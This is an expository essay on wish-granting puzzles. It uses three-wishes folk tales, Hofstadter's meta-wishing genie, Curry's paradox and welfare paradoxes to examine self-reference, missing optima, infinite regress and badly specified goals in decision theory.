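# Wish-granting puzzles: self-reference, infinite limits and badly specified goals in decision theory

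## What a genie needs from a wish

In the old folk-tale motif of the three wishes, a supernatural being grants someone three wishes, and the last is spent undoing the other two. Folklorists class these stories as type 750A, and Ashliman (2002), in *Foolish Wishes*, gathered versions from several countries. In the Swedish one, a fine lady borrows a brewing pan from an old woman and pays for the loan with three wishes. The old woman plans to wish for a big farm and a box full of money. But the cupboard holds only sour milk and hard bread for her husband's supper, so she sighs that she wishes she had the neighbour's sausage, and it appears on the table. Her husband comes home, hears what she has done, and wishes the sausage were sticking to her nose. They use the last wish to get rid of it.

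Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of ‘The Three Wishes’* (2018) traces the motif back to at least a ninth-century Persian book. In that version, a husband wishes for a larger penis, but it weighs him down. He then wishes away everything that embarrasses him, and has to use his third wish to recover what he started with. In one English version, the couple at least get their supper, because the black pudding comes off the man's nose and lands in a dish. Charles Perrault's 1693 French version, *Souhaits ridicules*, draws the moral that few men can put heaven's gifts to good use, according to the University of Colorado's summary.

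Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values, also uses such stories to examine aims separately from the means of achieving them. An ordinary plan can fail because of its aim, its method, its tools or bad luck. A genie takes care of everything except the aim. Aristotle made a similar distinction in *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he wrote that "wish relates rather to the end, choice to the means". People wish to be healthy, and they choose the acts that will make them so. Someone with a genie has no such acts to choose, so if the result is bad, the request is the place to look for the fault.

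A "genie" here is any agent or mechanism that brings about whatever a wish specifies, within stated powers and rules. It need not have a mind. One example is the Outcome Pump, a device imagined by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which makes a specified outcome more probable by resetting time when other outcomes occur.

On the classic view, even a genie with unlimited power could not grant a contradictory wish. Thomas Aquinas argued in *God's Power*, in the thirteenth century, that a thing is absolutely possible when its description is free of contradiction, and that omnipotence is power over everything possible in that sense. God's inability to make a man who is a donkey is therefore no "defect in God's power", because there is nothing there to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* gives the argument in modern form. If an agent could bring about an impossible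 state of affairs, that state could obtain, and so it would not be impossible. Descartes seems to have thought otherwise. The contemporary philosopher Earl Conee defends unrestricted power by arguing that an agent can have the power to do something even if it could not possibly do it. This would be little help to the wisher, since the genie could not possibly use such a power to grant the wish.

### Conditions, quantities and procedures

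The simplest wish is a condition. In *Decision*, Richard Jeffrey treats an option as a proposition, meaning a set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be), and a choice as a decision to make that proposition true. When the English woodman wishes for a link of black pudding in front of him, he picks out every world in which there is one, and the genie may deliver any of them, including those where the pudding is poisoned or the house is on fire.

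A single wish can also combine conditions that the tales treat as separate wishes. Perrault's woodcutter thinks he must use his last wish either to become king or to remove a sausage from his wife's nose. He could wish for both, because the worlds in which he is king *and* her nose is clear form a set like any other, and Jupiter promised to grant his wishes "whatever these may be". A limit of three wishes therefore restricts very little unless some rule fixes what counts as one wish.

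The wisher can give the genie a quantity to maximize instead of a condition to satisfy. The usual quantity is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. *Utility Theory*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, gives the example of someone whose goal is coffee. That goal gives no guidance if there is no coffee, or if it takes half an hour to arrive. A ranking of coffee above orange juice above tea covers those cases too. If only the order matters, the utilities of the three drinks can be 3, 2 and 1, or equally 50, 7 and 0. A condition is a coarse utility function that assigns 1 to every acceptable outcome and 0 to the rest.

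Once chance comes in, the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Jeffrey's measure of how desirable it is that a proposition A be true is the expected utility given A:

des A = E(u | A)

The value of a condition A is the sum, over all the worlds in A, of each world's utility times its probability given A. This value depends on how the genie picks among the worlds that meet the condition. Suppose the woodman gives no pudding a utility of 0, a pudding on the plate 1 and a pudding on the nose −20. If he thinks the genie will choose the plate 19 times in 20, the wish "let there be a pudding" is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−20) = −0.05 to him, so he should keep quiet.

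The formula uses conditional probability, which divides by the probability of A. People often wish for things they are sure are false, which means they give them a probability of zero. *Wishing, Decision Theory, and Two-Dimensional Content* points out that the expected value of such wishes is undefined. A trusted genie solves part of this problem, because a person who believes in the genie no longer gives the kingdom a probability of zero. A contradiction still has a probability of zero, even with a genie.

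The remaining form of wish specifies a procedure, such as doing whatever I would choose if I had thought longer, or whatever some adviser recommends. In the Hungarian version of the tale, the fairy promises the husband three wishes "that your wife may propose", which leaves the content to her. In an Indian tale from the *Panchatantra*, a weaver decides what to ask of a tree spirit by consulting his friend the barber, who recommends a kingdom, and then his wife, who recommends a second head and another pair of arms so that he can weave two cloths at once. He follows his wife's advice, and the neighbours mistake him for a demon and beat him to death. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has a more ambitious procedure: "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". A procedure saves the wisher from having to describe an outcome, but somebody still has to carry it out, and it has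 to produce an answer.

### A settled meaning

A genie can act on a wish only if the wish has a settled meaning and at least one outcome satisfies it. If the wisher asked for the best option, a best option must also exist. Finally, the wording must match what the wisher wants.

The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true," is the standard example of a sentence whose meaning looks clear but which cannot consistently be called true or not true. If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it describes, so it is true.

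Self-reference alone does not create a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) compares the liar with two harmless sentences, "This sentence is true" and "This sentence contains four words" (it has five, so it is false). The idea of a fixed point, a value that a rule maps to itself, makes the difference exact. The rule "halve the number and add one" has the fixed point 2, since half of 2 is 1 and adding one gives 2 again, while the rule "add one" has no fixed point. For a self-referring sentence, the rule takes the truth value we suppose the sentence has and returns the truth value it would then have.

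| Sentence | Suppose it true | Suppose it false | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is not true" | false | true | none |
| "This sentence is true" | true | false | true; false |
| "This sentence contains four words" | false | false | false |

Only the last row gives exactly one consistent answer. The middle row gives two, and the genie has no basis for choosing between them. A wish about whether it will itself be granted could belong in any of the three rows, and the wish not to be granted probably belongs in the top one.

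The loop can also run through more than one sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives an example in which Max claims that what Agnes said is true, and Agnes claims that what Max said is not true. Neither mentions their own remark. Yet if Max is right, then Agnes is right, which makes him wrong. If he is wrong, then she is right, which makes him right.

Logicians have two well-known ways of blocking the liar paradox. Alfred Tarski sorted languages into levels and let a sentence refer only to the truth of sentences on lower levels. This prevents L from being formed, but it also rules out many harmless statements. In Saul Kripke's example, Nixon says that everything Jones said about Watergate is true, and Jones says that most of what Nixon said about it is false. Each remark would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet the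 pair may or may not be paradoxical, depending on which of the two men's other statements about Watergate are true.

Kripke's own construction, from 1975, adds a third value, "undefined". It begins with no verdicts about which sentences are true, and at each stage it passes on the verdicts of the stage before. Verdicts accumulate and none is ever withdrawn, until a stage comes that adds nothing new. That stage is a fixed point of the whole construction. The liar never receives a verdict, and stays undefined. In the three-valued logic that Kripke uses, "not" swaps true and false but leaves "undefined" alone, so the top row of the table does have a fixed point after all. The relief is partial, because "This sentence is either false or undefined" starts the trouble again. (Logicians also call L itself a fixed point, of the predicate "not true". That is a fact about how to build the sentence.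 It does not mean that L has a consistent truth value.)

### An outcome, and a best one

A wish can be clear and still be impossible to satisfy. Anyone who understands "Give me a shapeless cube" can see that no possible world would satisfy it. Aquinas has a subtler case. He holds that once Socrates has sat, even God cannot make it the case that he never sat, since Socrates would then both have sat and not have sat. By the same reasoning, the old couple's third wish can take the sausage away, but it cannot undo the fact that they wished for one.

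A wish for the best outcome raises a further difficulty even when the genie has a full supply of outcomes, because there may be no best one. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* presents economists' simplest picture of rational choice, in which an agent ranks the alternatives, rules out the unavailable ones and takes whatever is then at the top. This assumes that there is a top. Suppose a genie offers one option for each whole number n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and option n has the value 1 − 1/n. The values start at 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and keep rising without ever reaching 1. This set of values has no maximum, meaning a best value that is actually in the set, because option n + 1 always beats option n. It does have a supremum, the least value that no option exceeds, which is 1. For any smaller number, some option exceeds it; option 1001, for example, is worth more than 0.999.

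So "give me the best of these" picks out no option, even though every option is available and any two are easy to compare. A person content with 0.99 could have it at n = 100, but would then be wishing for an option that meets a condition, not for the best one. The values 1, 2, 3 and so on are worse, because they have no finite upper bound. Allowing infinite quantities does not help either. Georg Cantor, who founded the arithmetic of infinite numbers, held that there is no largest infinite cardinal, so a genie asked for the largest possible quantity of gold or energy would need some other reason to stop at a particular amount.

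The number 1 in the first example is also the limit of the sequence, because the values eventually get and stay as close to 1 as anyone likes. A limit need not share the features of the terms that lead to it. For example, every value 1 − 1/n is below 1, but the limit is not. Some sequences have no limit, such as 1, −1, 1, −1, and so on, which alternates forever between the two numbers. This sequence still has a maximum of 1, so whether a sequence has a best value is a separate question from whether it has a limit.

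If a wish takes the form of an endless procedure, that procedure may have no limit. Suppose Perrault's woodcutter asks for whatever he would decide after reconsidering for ever, but he would favour the kingdom one day and restoring his wife's nose the next. Each day's decision is definite, but the decisions never converge on an outcome.

### What the wisher wants

The remaining requirement is that the wisher state what he intends. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), take genie stories to be about "the gap between wishes as stated and wishes as intended". King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The wish was granted exactly as stated, so his bread, his wine and his daughter turned to gold too. Schneier and Raghavan think that he could not have listed all the restrictions in advance. One reader of the essay replied that he could have asked for gold only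 from the rocks he touched. That wish would have saved his daughter, but it is much easier to think of once one knows what happened to her.

A wish meant to repair an earlier one can quickly go wrong, as it does in the *1001 Nights* version of the three wishes, which is close to the Persian one. Burdened with an organ as big as a column, the husband prays, "rid me of this thing", and it disappears completely, which satisfies his words although he only wanted it to be smaller.

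The wish for a sausage in the Swedish tale fails differently. The old woman did want a sausage, and she got one. Her wish was clear and possible to grant, and it did not require a best outcome to exist. But she wanted a farm more, and "I wish I had that sausage" does not express that preference. A utility function would have expressed it if she had included the farm.

Outcomes can also differ in how they come about. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), a father wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer after the son dies in an accident at work. Jeffrey discusses a milder case, in which a person would rather gain $1,000 by work than by theft. He splits the outcome in two, "$1,000 by work" and "$1,000 by theft", and gives each its own utility. The same method would separate "£200 from savings" from "£200 for a dead son". But somebody has to think of the distinction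 before the wish is made, and the father thought only of the money.

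## The wish for more wishes

A wisher who cannot think of every distinction in advance might want extra wishes. One wish can combine any number of conditions, but with more wishes he could see the result of an earlier one and try again. Storytellers usually forbid wishing for more wishes. The genie in Disney's *Aladdin* offers three wishes but says "ixnay on the wishing for more wishes", a line quoted in *Meta Wishes* (2022), a post on the mathematics blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP.

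Douglas Hofstadter gave a logical reason for the rule in *Little Harmonic Labyrinth*, a dialogue in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). A genie offers Achilles three wishes, and Achilles asks for a hundred wishes instead. The genie replies that he doesn't grant meta-wishes. When Achilles says, "I wish you'd tell me what a 'meta-wish' is!", the genie refuses again, because that is a meta-meta-wish. At the Tortoise's suggestion, Achilles asks a question instead of making a wish, and the genie explains that a meta-wish is a wish about wishes. He may grant only plain wishes, such as a wish for ten bottles of beer.

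### Levels of wishes

The genie sorts wishes into levels, or types, much as Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead sorted propositions in their theory of types. Plain wishes, which are about things other than wishes, are on level 0. Wishes about plain wishes are on level 1, and in general a wish may refer only to wishes on levels below its own. No wish is on a level below its own, so no wish can refer to itself. Tarski's levels of language rule out self-reference in the same way for sentences about truth.

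Achilles's wish need not refer to itself. A wish for a hundred plain wishes refers only to wishes on level 0, so it fits on level 1, and a genie who only wanted to avoid loops could grant it. He would have to refuse a wish for "a hundred wishes of any kind I like", because one of those might be about the wish that produced it. Hofstadter's genie refuses every wish above level 0, which is stricter than the hierarchy requires.

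This strictness rules out some harmless requests. Achilles wanted only a definition, and he got it as soon as he left out the words "I wish". A warning before each wish took effect would have helped the old woman who wasted her wish on a sausage, but "I wish to be warned before I waste a wish" is also a meta-wish.

Weiss made a similar complaint about Russell and Whitehead in *The Theory of Types*. He read them as holding that statements about all propositions are meaningless. That would rule out harmless claims such as "all propositions are representable by symbols". It would also rule out "all meanings are limited by a context", which a defender of types might well want to assert. Hofstadter's genie has the same problem when he describes his own superiors. He needs a word for genies of every level, and admits that the word he uses, "Djinn", is typeless.

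Because the levels sort wishes by what they are about, a wisher can also get round the ban by asking for something that is not a wish. In *Meta Wishes*, a woman traps a leprechaun, who owes her three wishes. She takes two pots of gold and then asks for ten oil lamps, each with a genie who can grant three wishes. The lamps are only objects. If she spends the third wish from every genie on ten more lamps, her wishes number

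3 + 30 + 300 + 3,000 + …

The leprechaun uses a mathematical joke to avoid granting her wishes. Each of the numbers 1, 10, 100 and so on is a power of 2 raised to the power log₂ 10, which is about 3.32. He compares her total with three times the larger series 1^3.32 + 2^3.32 + 3^3.32 + …, to which the Riemann zeta function assigns the value 0.0060. Three times that is about 0.018, so he declares that she is owed less than one-fiftieth of a wish, and only whole wishes count. But the zeta value is not an ordinary sum, and her actual total passes 0.018 with the first pot of gold and grows without bound. If he had misapplied the usual formula for a geometric series, he would have got 3/(1 − 10), or minus one-third of a wish.

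*Constraints for wish construction* (2011), a blog post that tries to write watertight rules for genies, blocks wishes for more lamps by ruling that nothing a wish creates may have magical effects. But its author points out that if the original lamp can change hands, the wisher can ask for an army of loyal minions and pass it around. If the lamp gives three wishes to each new holder, a thousand minions would have three thousand wishes, and one of those could create another thousand minions. A rule against any outcome that leaves the wisher with more than three wishes would stop the lamps, but it would stop the minions only if it also counted wishes that other people make on his behalf. A man with a devoted family might then be over the limit before he made his first wish.

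### The endless chain of genies

Achilles is so disappointed that the genie tries to get him an exception. The genie takes out a silver Meta-Lamp, summons the Meta-Genie and asks her to suspend all type restrictions for one "Typeless Wish". She takes out a gold lamp and passes the request to the Meta-Meta-Genie, who passes it on in turn. If the genie had asked only for permission to grant one meta-wish, the Meta-Genie could perhaps have agreed on her own authority. But he asked for a suspension at every level, and every genie has levels above her own. Eventually the permission comes back down the chain, and Achilles uses his unrestricted wish to wish that it not be granted.

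The genies attribute the permission to GOD, which stands for "GOD Over Djinn". The first word of the expansion is the acronym itself, so the expansion never ends. For each genie, GOD is the whole chain of genies above it. The chain has no top, so GOD is not a single supreme genie.

The first genie promises Achilles an answer in one moment, the Meta-Genie asks for half a moment and the Meta-Meta-Genie for a quarter. These periods are nested, because each genie's time includes the wait for the one above. The first genie's own work therefore takes 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 of a moment, the Meta-Genie's takes 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and so on up the chain. The total is

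1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1

The lowest n genies take a total of 1 − 1/2ⁿ moments, which approaches 1 as n grows. In Hofstadter's story, Achilles gets his answer after exactly one moment.

Suppose each genie spends half of her working time on the way up and half on the way down. This gives the following schedule, in moments.

| Genie | Whole time taken | Passes the request up at | Receives permission at |
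|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Meta-Genie | 1/2 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Meta-Meta-Genie | 1/4 | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| Meta-Meta-Meta-Genie | 1/8 | 15/32 | 17/32 |

The last two columns both approach 1/2, one from below and the other from above. At exactly half a moment, every genie has passed the request up and none has received an answer.

A supertask is an infinite series of steps completed in a finite time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) separates two meanings of "complete", performing a final step and performing every step, which coincide for finite tasks. By half a moment, the genies have completed the upward journey only in the second sense, since each has done her part but none was last. The downward journey has no first step, because whichever genie we pick, the one above her received the permission earlier. Zeno's runner, Achilles, is in the same position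 if we trace his race backwards. Before he covered the first half of the track he must have covered a quarter of it, before that an eighth, and so on without a first stretch.

The halving times explain how an answer can arrive within a moment, but not why the answer is yes. Each genie grants permission if the one above grants it, and refuses if the one above refuses. This rule is consistent with every genie granting permission and also with every genie refusing. "This sentence is true" had the same problem, with two fixed points and nothing to determine which one holds. Citing the permission each genie received from the one above does not resolve this, because if they had all refused, each refusal would have had just as good an explanation.

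Infinite chains can produce a result that no single link supplies. The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton imagined a pyramid scheme in which an agent sells two shares in a business for $1,000 each. Each buyer splits his share in two and sells the halves for $1,000 each, which puts him $1,000 ahead and leaves two new buyers each $1,000 in debt. With a finite pool of agents, the last buyers are stuck with the debt. With an infinite pool, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, every debtor later sells and everyone makes a profit, even though each sale only moves money from one person to another. The genies' permission likewise originates with no one. But Earman and Norton fixed the price of every sale, which determines who ends up with what, while the only rule in the tower is that each answer must match the one above.

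The genie also admits that messages sometimes get garbled. The chance is tiny at each link, but over the tower's infinitely many links a garbling somewhere is virtually certain. If each link independently had a one-in-a-million chance of garbling a message, the message would get through ten million links intact only about 0.005% of the time. The genie takes comfort in thinking that many garblings cancel out. Two reversals of yes and no do cancel, but an infinite number of reversals is neither even nor odd, so counting them doesn't determine whether Achilles should hear yes or no.

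### Three linked wishes

In 2022 a contributor to an online philosophy forum tried to force a genie to grant infinitely many wishes by logic alone. Under the rules of this puzzle, the genie must grant any wish that does not explicitly conflict with the rules, and the wisher may not wish for additional wishes or for changes to the rules. The wisher then makes three wishes:

- Wish 1: that the genie grant wish 2 or wish 3.
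- Wish 2: that the genie grant wish 3 or not grant wish 1.
- Wish 3: infinitely many wishes.

Let A, B and C stand for "the genie grants wish 1", "the genie grants wish 2" and "the genie grants wish 3". The proof runs:

1. If A, then B or C. (Granting wish 1 makes its content true.)
2. If B, then not-A or C. (The same holds for wish 2.)
3. A. (The genie grants wish 1, which does not mention extra wishes.)
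4. Suppose not-C.
5. B or C, from 1 and 3.
6. B, from 5 and 4.
7. Not-A or C, from 2 and 6.
8. Not-A, from 7 and 4.
9. Lines 3 and 8 contradict each other.
10. So the supposition in line 4 is false: not not-C.
11. C. The genie grants infinitely many wishes.

The argument is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if lines 1 to 3 are. We can check this by looking at every case in which C is false.

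| A | B | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | holds | fails |
| true | false | fails | holds |
| false | true | holds | holds |
| false | false | holds | holds |

Whenever A is true and C is false, line 1 or line 2 fails. Lines 1 and 2 are both true only in the two rows where the genie refuses wish 1, so the contradiction depends on line 3, the premise that he must grant it. The proof has no premise that he must also grant wish 2, although the contributor thought he had to.

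The same rules forbid wish 3. If the genie must grant wish 1 and must also refuse wish 3, his duties are inconsistent, and the proof does not establish which he should break. The contributor anticipated this and suggested that the wisher might destroy reality instead of getting the wishes. Without wish 3, wish 1 reduces to "grant wish 2" and wish 2 to "do not grant wish 1", which is the same loop as in Max's and Agnes's remarks about each other. A genie cannot bring about a contradiction, so he would have to break a rule, and refusing wish 1 would be the least drastic way to do it.

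The contributor mentioned a shorter version but disliked its direct self-reference. In that version, wish 1 is that the genie grant wish 2 or not grant wish 1, and wish 2 is for infinitely many wishes. In classical logic, "not-A or C" is equivalent to "if A, then C", so wish 1 amounts to "If the genie grants this wish, I get infinitely many wishes."

This has the form of Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry, who published a version in 1942. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) uses the sentence k, "If k is true then time is infinite". Suppose k is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and its condition is met, so time is infinite. We have shown, without relying on that supposition, that if k is true then time is infinite. But that is k itself, so k is true, and therefore time is infinite. The same argument would prove that all numbers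 are prime.

Suppose the genie grants wish 1. Then its content holds, and the wisher gets infinitely many wishes. So if the genie grants wish 1, the wisher gets infinitely many wishes. Wish 1 asks for exactly this conditional, so it comes true whatever the genie does. A sentence is true whenever its content holds, but a wish can come true without the genie having granted it. Someone who wishes for rain on a day when it was going to rain anyway gets what he wished for, even if the genie does nothing. If the genie refuses wish 1, the clause "or not grant wish 1" comes true, and he still has not granted it. The argument reaches infinite wishes only if every wish that comes true counts as granted, or if some rule compels the genie to grant wish 1.

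Logicians cannot refuse a sentence, so they have to give up something else. One option is to restrict the principles about truth, as Tarski did with his levels. Changing how "not" works is not enough, because Curry's paradox does not depend on negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-valued logic due to Jan Łukasiewicz that can handle the liar paradox but not a Curry sentence built from a repeated "if". Other logicians therefore change the logic of "if". Some of them object that the argument uses the supposition "k is true" twice, once to obtain the conditional and once to apply it, but counts it only once when drawing the conclusion. Others reject the final step from "if k is true then time is infinite" and "k is true" to "time is infinite". A genie who adopted either repair would have to reason that way about other matters too, so refusing the wish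 would be simpler.

Raymond Smullyan, in *The Riddle of Scheherezade and Other Amazing Puzzles, Ancient & Modern*, introduced a field he called "Coercive Logic", in which a promise to answer truthfully can force you to act. Suppose he offers you a million dollars to answer a yes/no question truthfully, and you accept. He then asks whether you will either answer no to this question or pay him two million dollars. If you answer no, you have done one of the two things he asked about, so your answer is false. You must therefore answer yes, and the only way to make that answer true is to pay him, which leaves you a million dollars poorer. You are bound to pay only because you agreed to answer truthfully, so you can avoid the loss by declining the offer.

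### Replacing references by contents

Another contributor to the forum replied that a wish that refers to other wishes is equivalent to one that spells out their contents, and that the genie should apply his rules to the spelled-out version. The simplest case supports this. Suppose the genie refuses someone's wish for infinitely many wishes, and the person then wishes for the genie to grant the previous wish. Nobody thinks the genie must now agree, even though the new wish does not mention any number of wishes.

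The same contributor objected that the genie cannot grant a wish that refers to wishes he has not yet heard. He could promise to grant wish 2 whatever it turned out to be, but he would then be bound to grant anything. If he waits for all three wishes, he can replace each reference to a wish with the text of that wish. "Grant wish 2 or wish 3" becomes "give me infinitely many wishes, or do not grant wish 1, or give me infinitely many wishes". Removing the repetition leaves "give me infinitely many wishes, or do not grant wish 1", so one round of replacement reduces the three-wish version to the two-wish version. But the result still refers to wish 1, and replacing that reference inserts another copy of the same text, which refers to wish 1 again, so the process never ends.

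The genie could stop as soon as a forbidden request appeared in the text. This rule would catch wish 1 in the first round. But it would also catch "a horse or infinitely many wishes", which he can satisfy with a horse, and "I wish that my enemy never gets infinitely many wishes", which gives nobody any wishes.

The genie could instead reject every wish for which the replacement never ends. The puzzle's inventor considered this rule and concluded that wishes 1 and 2 might not be proper wishes. But the rule would also exclude useful requests. After *The Monkey's Paw*, a careful wisher might ask for £200 and add "and let nobody come to harm through the granting of this wish". Replacing "this wish" by its contents brings back the same phrase, so the genie would reject the clause that might have saved the son. The wisher could rephrase the request as "£200, obtained in a way that harms nobody",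 just as Achilles could rephrase his wish as a question, but would have to know to do so.

A sentence can have a settled meaning even if replacing its reference to itself would never end. "This sentence contains four words" is false, since it contains five, although nobody could finish replacing "this sentence" with the sentence itself. Each replacement would also change the number of words, which is what the sentence is about.

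A better repair is to drop the word "explicitly" from the genie's rules and have him refuse a wish when no permitted outcome would count as granting it. He can apply this test without replacing anything. Wish 3 fails immediately. To grant wish 1, he would have to grant wish 2 without granting wish 3, and wish 2 would then require him not to grant wish 1. No permitted outcome both grants and refuses wish 1, so he refuses it. That refusal satisfies wish 2, which he can grant without doing anything more. This is the third row of the table. Under the same rule, a wish for "a horse or infinitely many wishes" gets a horse, and the request for £200 without harm is allowed as long as there is some harmless way to provide the money.

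The test still leaves some wishes unsettled. Suppose the genie relents and gives Achilles infinitely many wishes, and Achilles uses each one to ask the genie to grant the next. None of these wishes refers to itself, even indirectly, but replacing each reference with the wish it refers to never leads to a bottle of beer or anything else the genie could deliver. The genie can grant them all or refuse them all without contradiction, and Achilles is no better off either way.

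## The wish not to be granted

In Hofstadter's *Little Harmonic Labyrinth*, the genies have lifted the type restrictions that would have stopped Achilles from making a wish about itself. He has just learned that a djinn who garbles a message gets a paddling if a Typeless Wish goes ungranted as a result, and he would love to watch. He says "I wish my wish would not be granted!" and something happens that Hofstadter declines to describe. The Tortoise later explains that "The System crashed". He and Achilles have spent an unknown time in Tumbolia, the land of dead hiccups and extinguished light bulbs. When they return, the lamp and the genie are gone.

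Achilles protests that he had not made his wish yet. If "my wish" had meant some later wish for ten bottles of beer, the genie could have obliged him by withholding the beer. But the genie took the remark itself to be the wish. The Tortoise's diagnosis is that the genie had to deny the wish in order to grant it, while denying it would amount to granting it. In full, the argument runs:

1. If the genie grants a wish, its content comes true.
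2. The content of this wish is that the genie does not grant it.
3. Suppose he grants it. Then, by 1 and 2, he does not grant it, which is a contradiction. So he does not grant it.
4. That is what Achilles asked for, so the content of his wish comes true.
5. If the content of a wish comes true, the genie has granted the wish.
6. So he has granted it, which contradicts line 3.

Line 5 is the premise that the Tortoise leaves unstated. It is false if granting a wish requires the genie to act, as in the earlier case of the rain that was coming anyway. Without line 5, the argument stops at line 4 and reaches no contradiction. The genie does not grant the wish, and the wish comes true.

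Calling the wish neither granted nor ungranted does not help someone who keeps line 5, because the argument does not depend on the assumption that one or the other must hold. It starts from the supposition that the genie grants the wish, which leads to a contradiction and so must be rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the liar sentence, which is a problem even for logicians who deny that every sentence is either true or not true.

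The wish belongs with the liar sentence, which has no fixed point, only if "granted" means "came true". If granting is an act, the only consistent answer is that the genie refuses. He may not even have broken his word, because he originally offered to have three of Achilles's wishes "realized", and refusing this one realizes it.

A genie can grant a wish without visibly doing anything, as when he grants "leave me alone" by staying in his lamp. He seems to grant a wish if he behaves as he does in order to make it come true, and succeeds. But the paradox returns if the genie refuses Achilles *in order to* give him what he wants. If the refusal succeeds, it counts as granting the wish, so the wish has not come true and the refusal has failed. If it fails, he has not granted the wish, which is what Achilles wanted, so the refusal has succeeded. An order in the video game *Portal 2*, quoted by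 OUPblog, has the same structure: "New Mission: Refuse this Mission!" A player who never reads the order can easily do what it asks, but one who tries to obey it cannot. To avoid the paradox, the genie has to refuse for some other reason, such as being tired of Achilles.

### The desire to be badly off

Line 5 is much harder to give up for desires, because a desire can be satisfied without anyone granting it. Philosophers usually count a desire as satisfied when its content is true, even if no one brought that about and the person never finds out. Desire-satisfaction theories explain welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it, in terms of desires for things wanted for their own sake. Each such desire makes the life better if satisfied and worse if frustrated, in proportion to its strength.

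*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) discusses a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he wants to be badly off. He takes an arduous, boring and insignificant job, and it makes him miserable. He seems to be a counterexample to the theory that satisfying a person's desires makes them better off, since he gets what he wants and it does him no good. Heathwood replies that it does him a little good. The man has one satisfied desire and a great many frustrated ones, because being bored involves wanting to do something else. The satisfied desire must count for less than the frustrated ones, because otherwise he would not be badly off and his desire to be badly off would not be satisfied.

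That leaves the case in which the desire to be badly off is stronger than all the frustrations combined. Fred Feldman pointed out the resulting paradox in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), and Bradley's *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (2007) gives a simple version. Epimenides has two desires. The first, of strength 5, is for an apple, which he does not get, so it contributes −5. The second, of strength 10, is that his life go badly.

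- If the desire for a bad life is satisfied, it contributes +10. His total is 10 − 5 = +5, so his life goes well and the desire is not satisfied.
- If it is frustrated, it contributes −10. His total is −10 − 5 = −15, so his life goes badly and the desire is satisfied.

The paradox depends on how the rest of his life is going. Suppose we keep the desire at strength 10 and vary what everything else contributes. A life counts as bad when its total is below zero.

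| Everything else | Total if the desire is satisfied | Total if it is frustrated | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | −30 | satisfied |
| −5 | +5 | −15 | none |
| +5 | +15 | −5 | none |
| +20 | +30 | +10 | frustrated |

Someone who wants his life to go badly can get his wish if his life is otherwise wretched, and can fail to get it if his life is otherwise splendid. A contradiction arises only when everything else in his life adds up to at least −10 but less than +10.

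Some subjectivists, who hold that our attitudes determine what is good for us, have recently changed how they count harms. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) illustrates their proposal with cats. If you hate cats, having one is bad for you, whereas on an older proposal not having one is good for you. A theory of this kind might subtract only for things a person is averse to, and not for frustrated desires. But suppose Epimenides is averse, with strength 5, to going without an apple. He still starts at −5. If his desire for a bad life is satisfied, his total is +5, as before. If it is not, his total stays at −5, which is a bad life, so the desire is satisfied after all.

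### Blaming the theory or the desire

One response is to reject the desire-satisfaction theory. A simple hedonist, who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, can add up Epimenides's pleasures and pains without asking what he wants. However, Bradley shows that more elaborate kinds of hedonism have the same problem. Feldman considered a version in which a pleasure is worth more if what the person takes pleasure in is true. Suppose such pleasures count double, and Epimenides has pains worth −15 and takes pleasure of degree 10 in the thought that his life is bad. If the thought is true, his total is 20 − 15 = +5, so his life is good and the thought is false. If the thought is false, his total is 10 − 15 = −5, so his life is bad and the thought is true. Theories on which true beliefs or achievements improve a life can have the same problem.

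All of these theories make welfare depend partly on whether the world matches a person's attitudes. Their supporters want this because of cases such as Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users any experiences they like. Someone in the machine may be delighted because he believes he has climbed a mountain, though he has never been near it. Simple hedonism avoids Bradley's paradox, but it implies that this man is as well off as a real climber who feels the same. Bradley does not settle whether avoiding that result is worth accepting the paradox.

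A supporter of the desire theory could instead restrict which desires count. Bradley considers leaving out desires about one's own desires, but this would exclude a smoker's desire to stop wanting cigarettes, and most people who accept the theory would say her life improves when she gets her wish. Leaving out desires about one's whole life does not work either. Suppose a man lives for two days and has one desire on each. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to have gone well. If Tuesday goes well, his Tuesday desire is satisfied, so Wednesday does not go well. That means his Wednesday desire is frustrated, so Tuesday did not go well. If Tuesday does not go well, the same reasoning shows that it does.

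Leaving out unworthy desires may not remove the paradox. A man who has done terrible things might want a bad life because he thinks justice requires it, and many people would think better of him for that. One could reply that he wants justice, and wants to suffer only as a means to it. But then his desire for justice creates the paradox, because it is satisfied only if his life goes badly.

Heathwood thinks that desire theorists have no special problem here, because similar paradoxes arise without assuming any theory of welfare. If someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, that desire is satisfied if and only if it is not. Hedonists have to deal with this paradox too. Heathwood suggests that perhaps nobody can have such a desire, even if it seems that someone could. He argues that whatever solves this puzzle will also solve the one about welfare.

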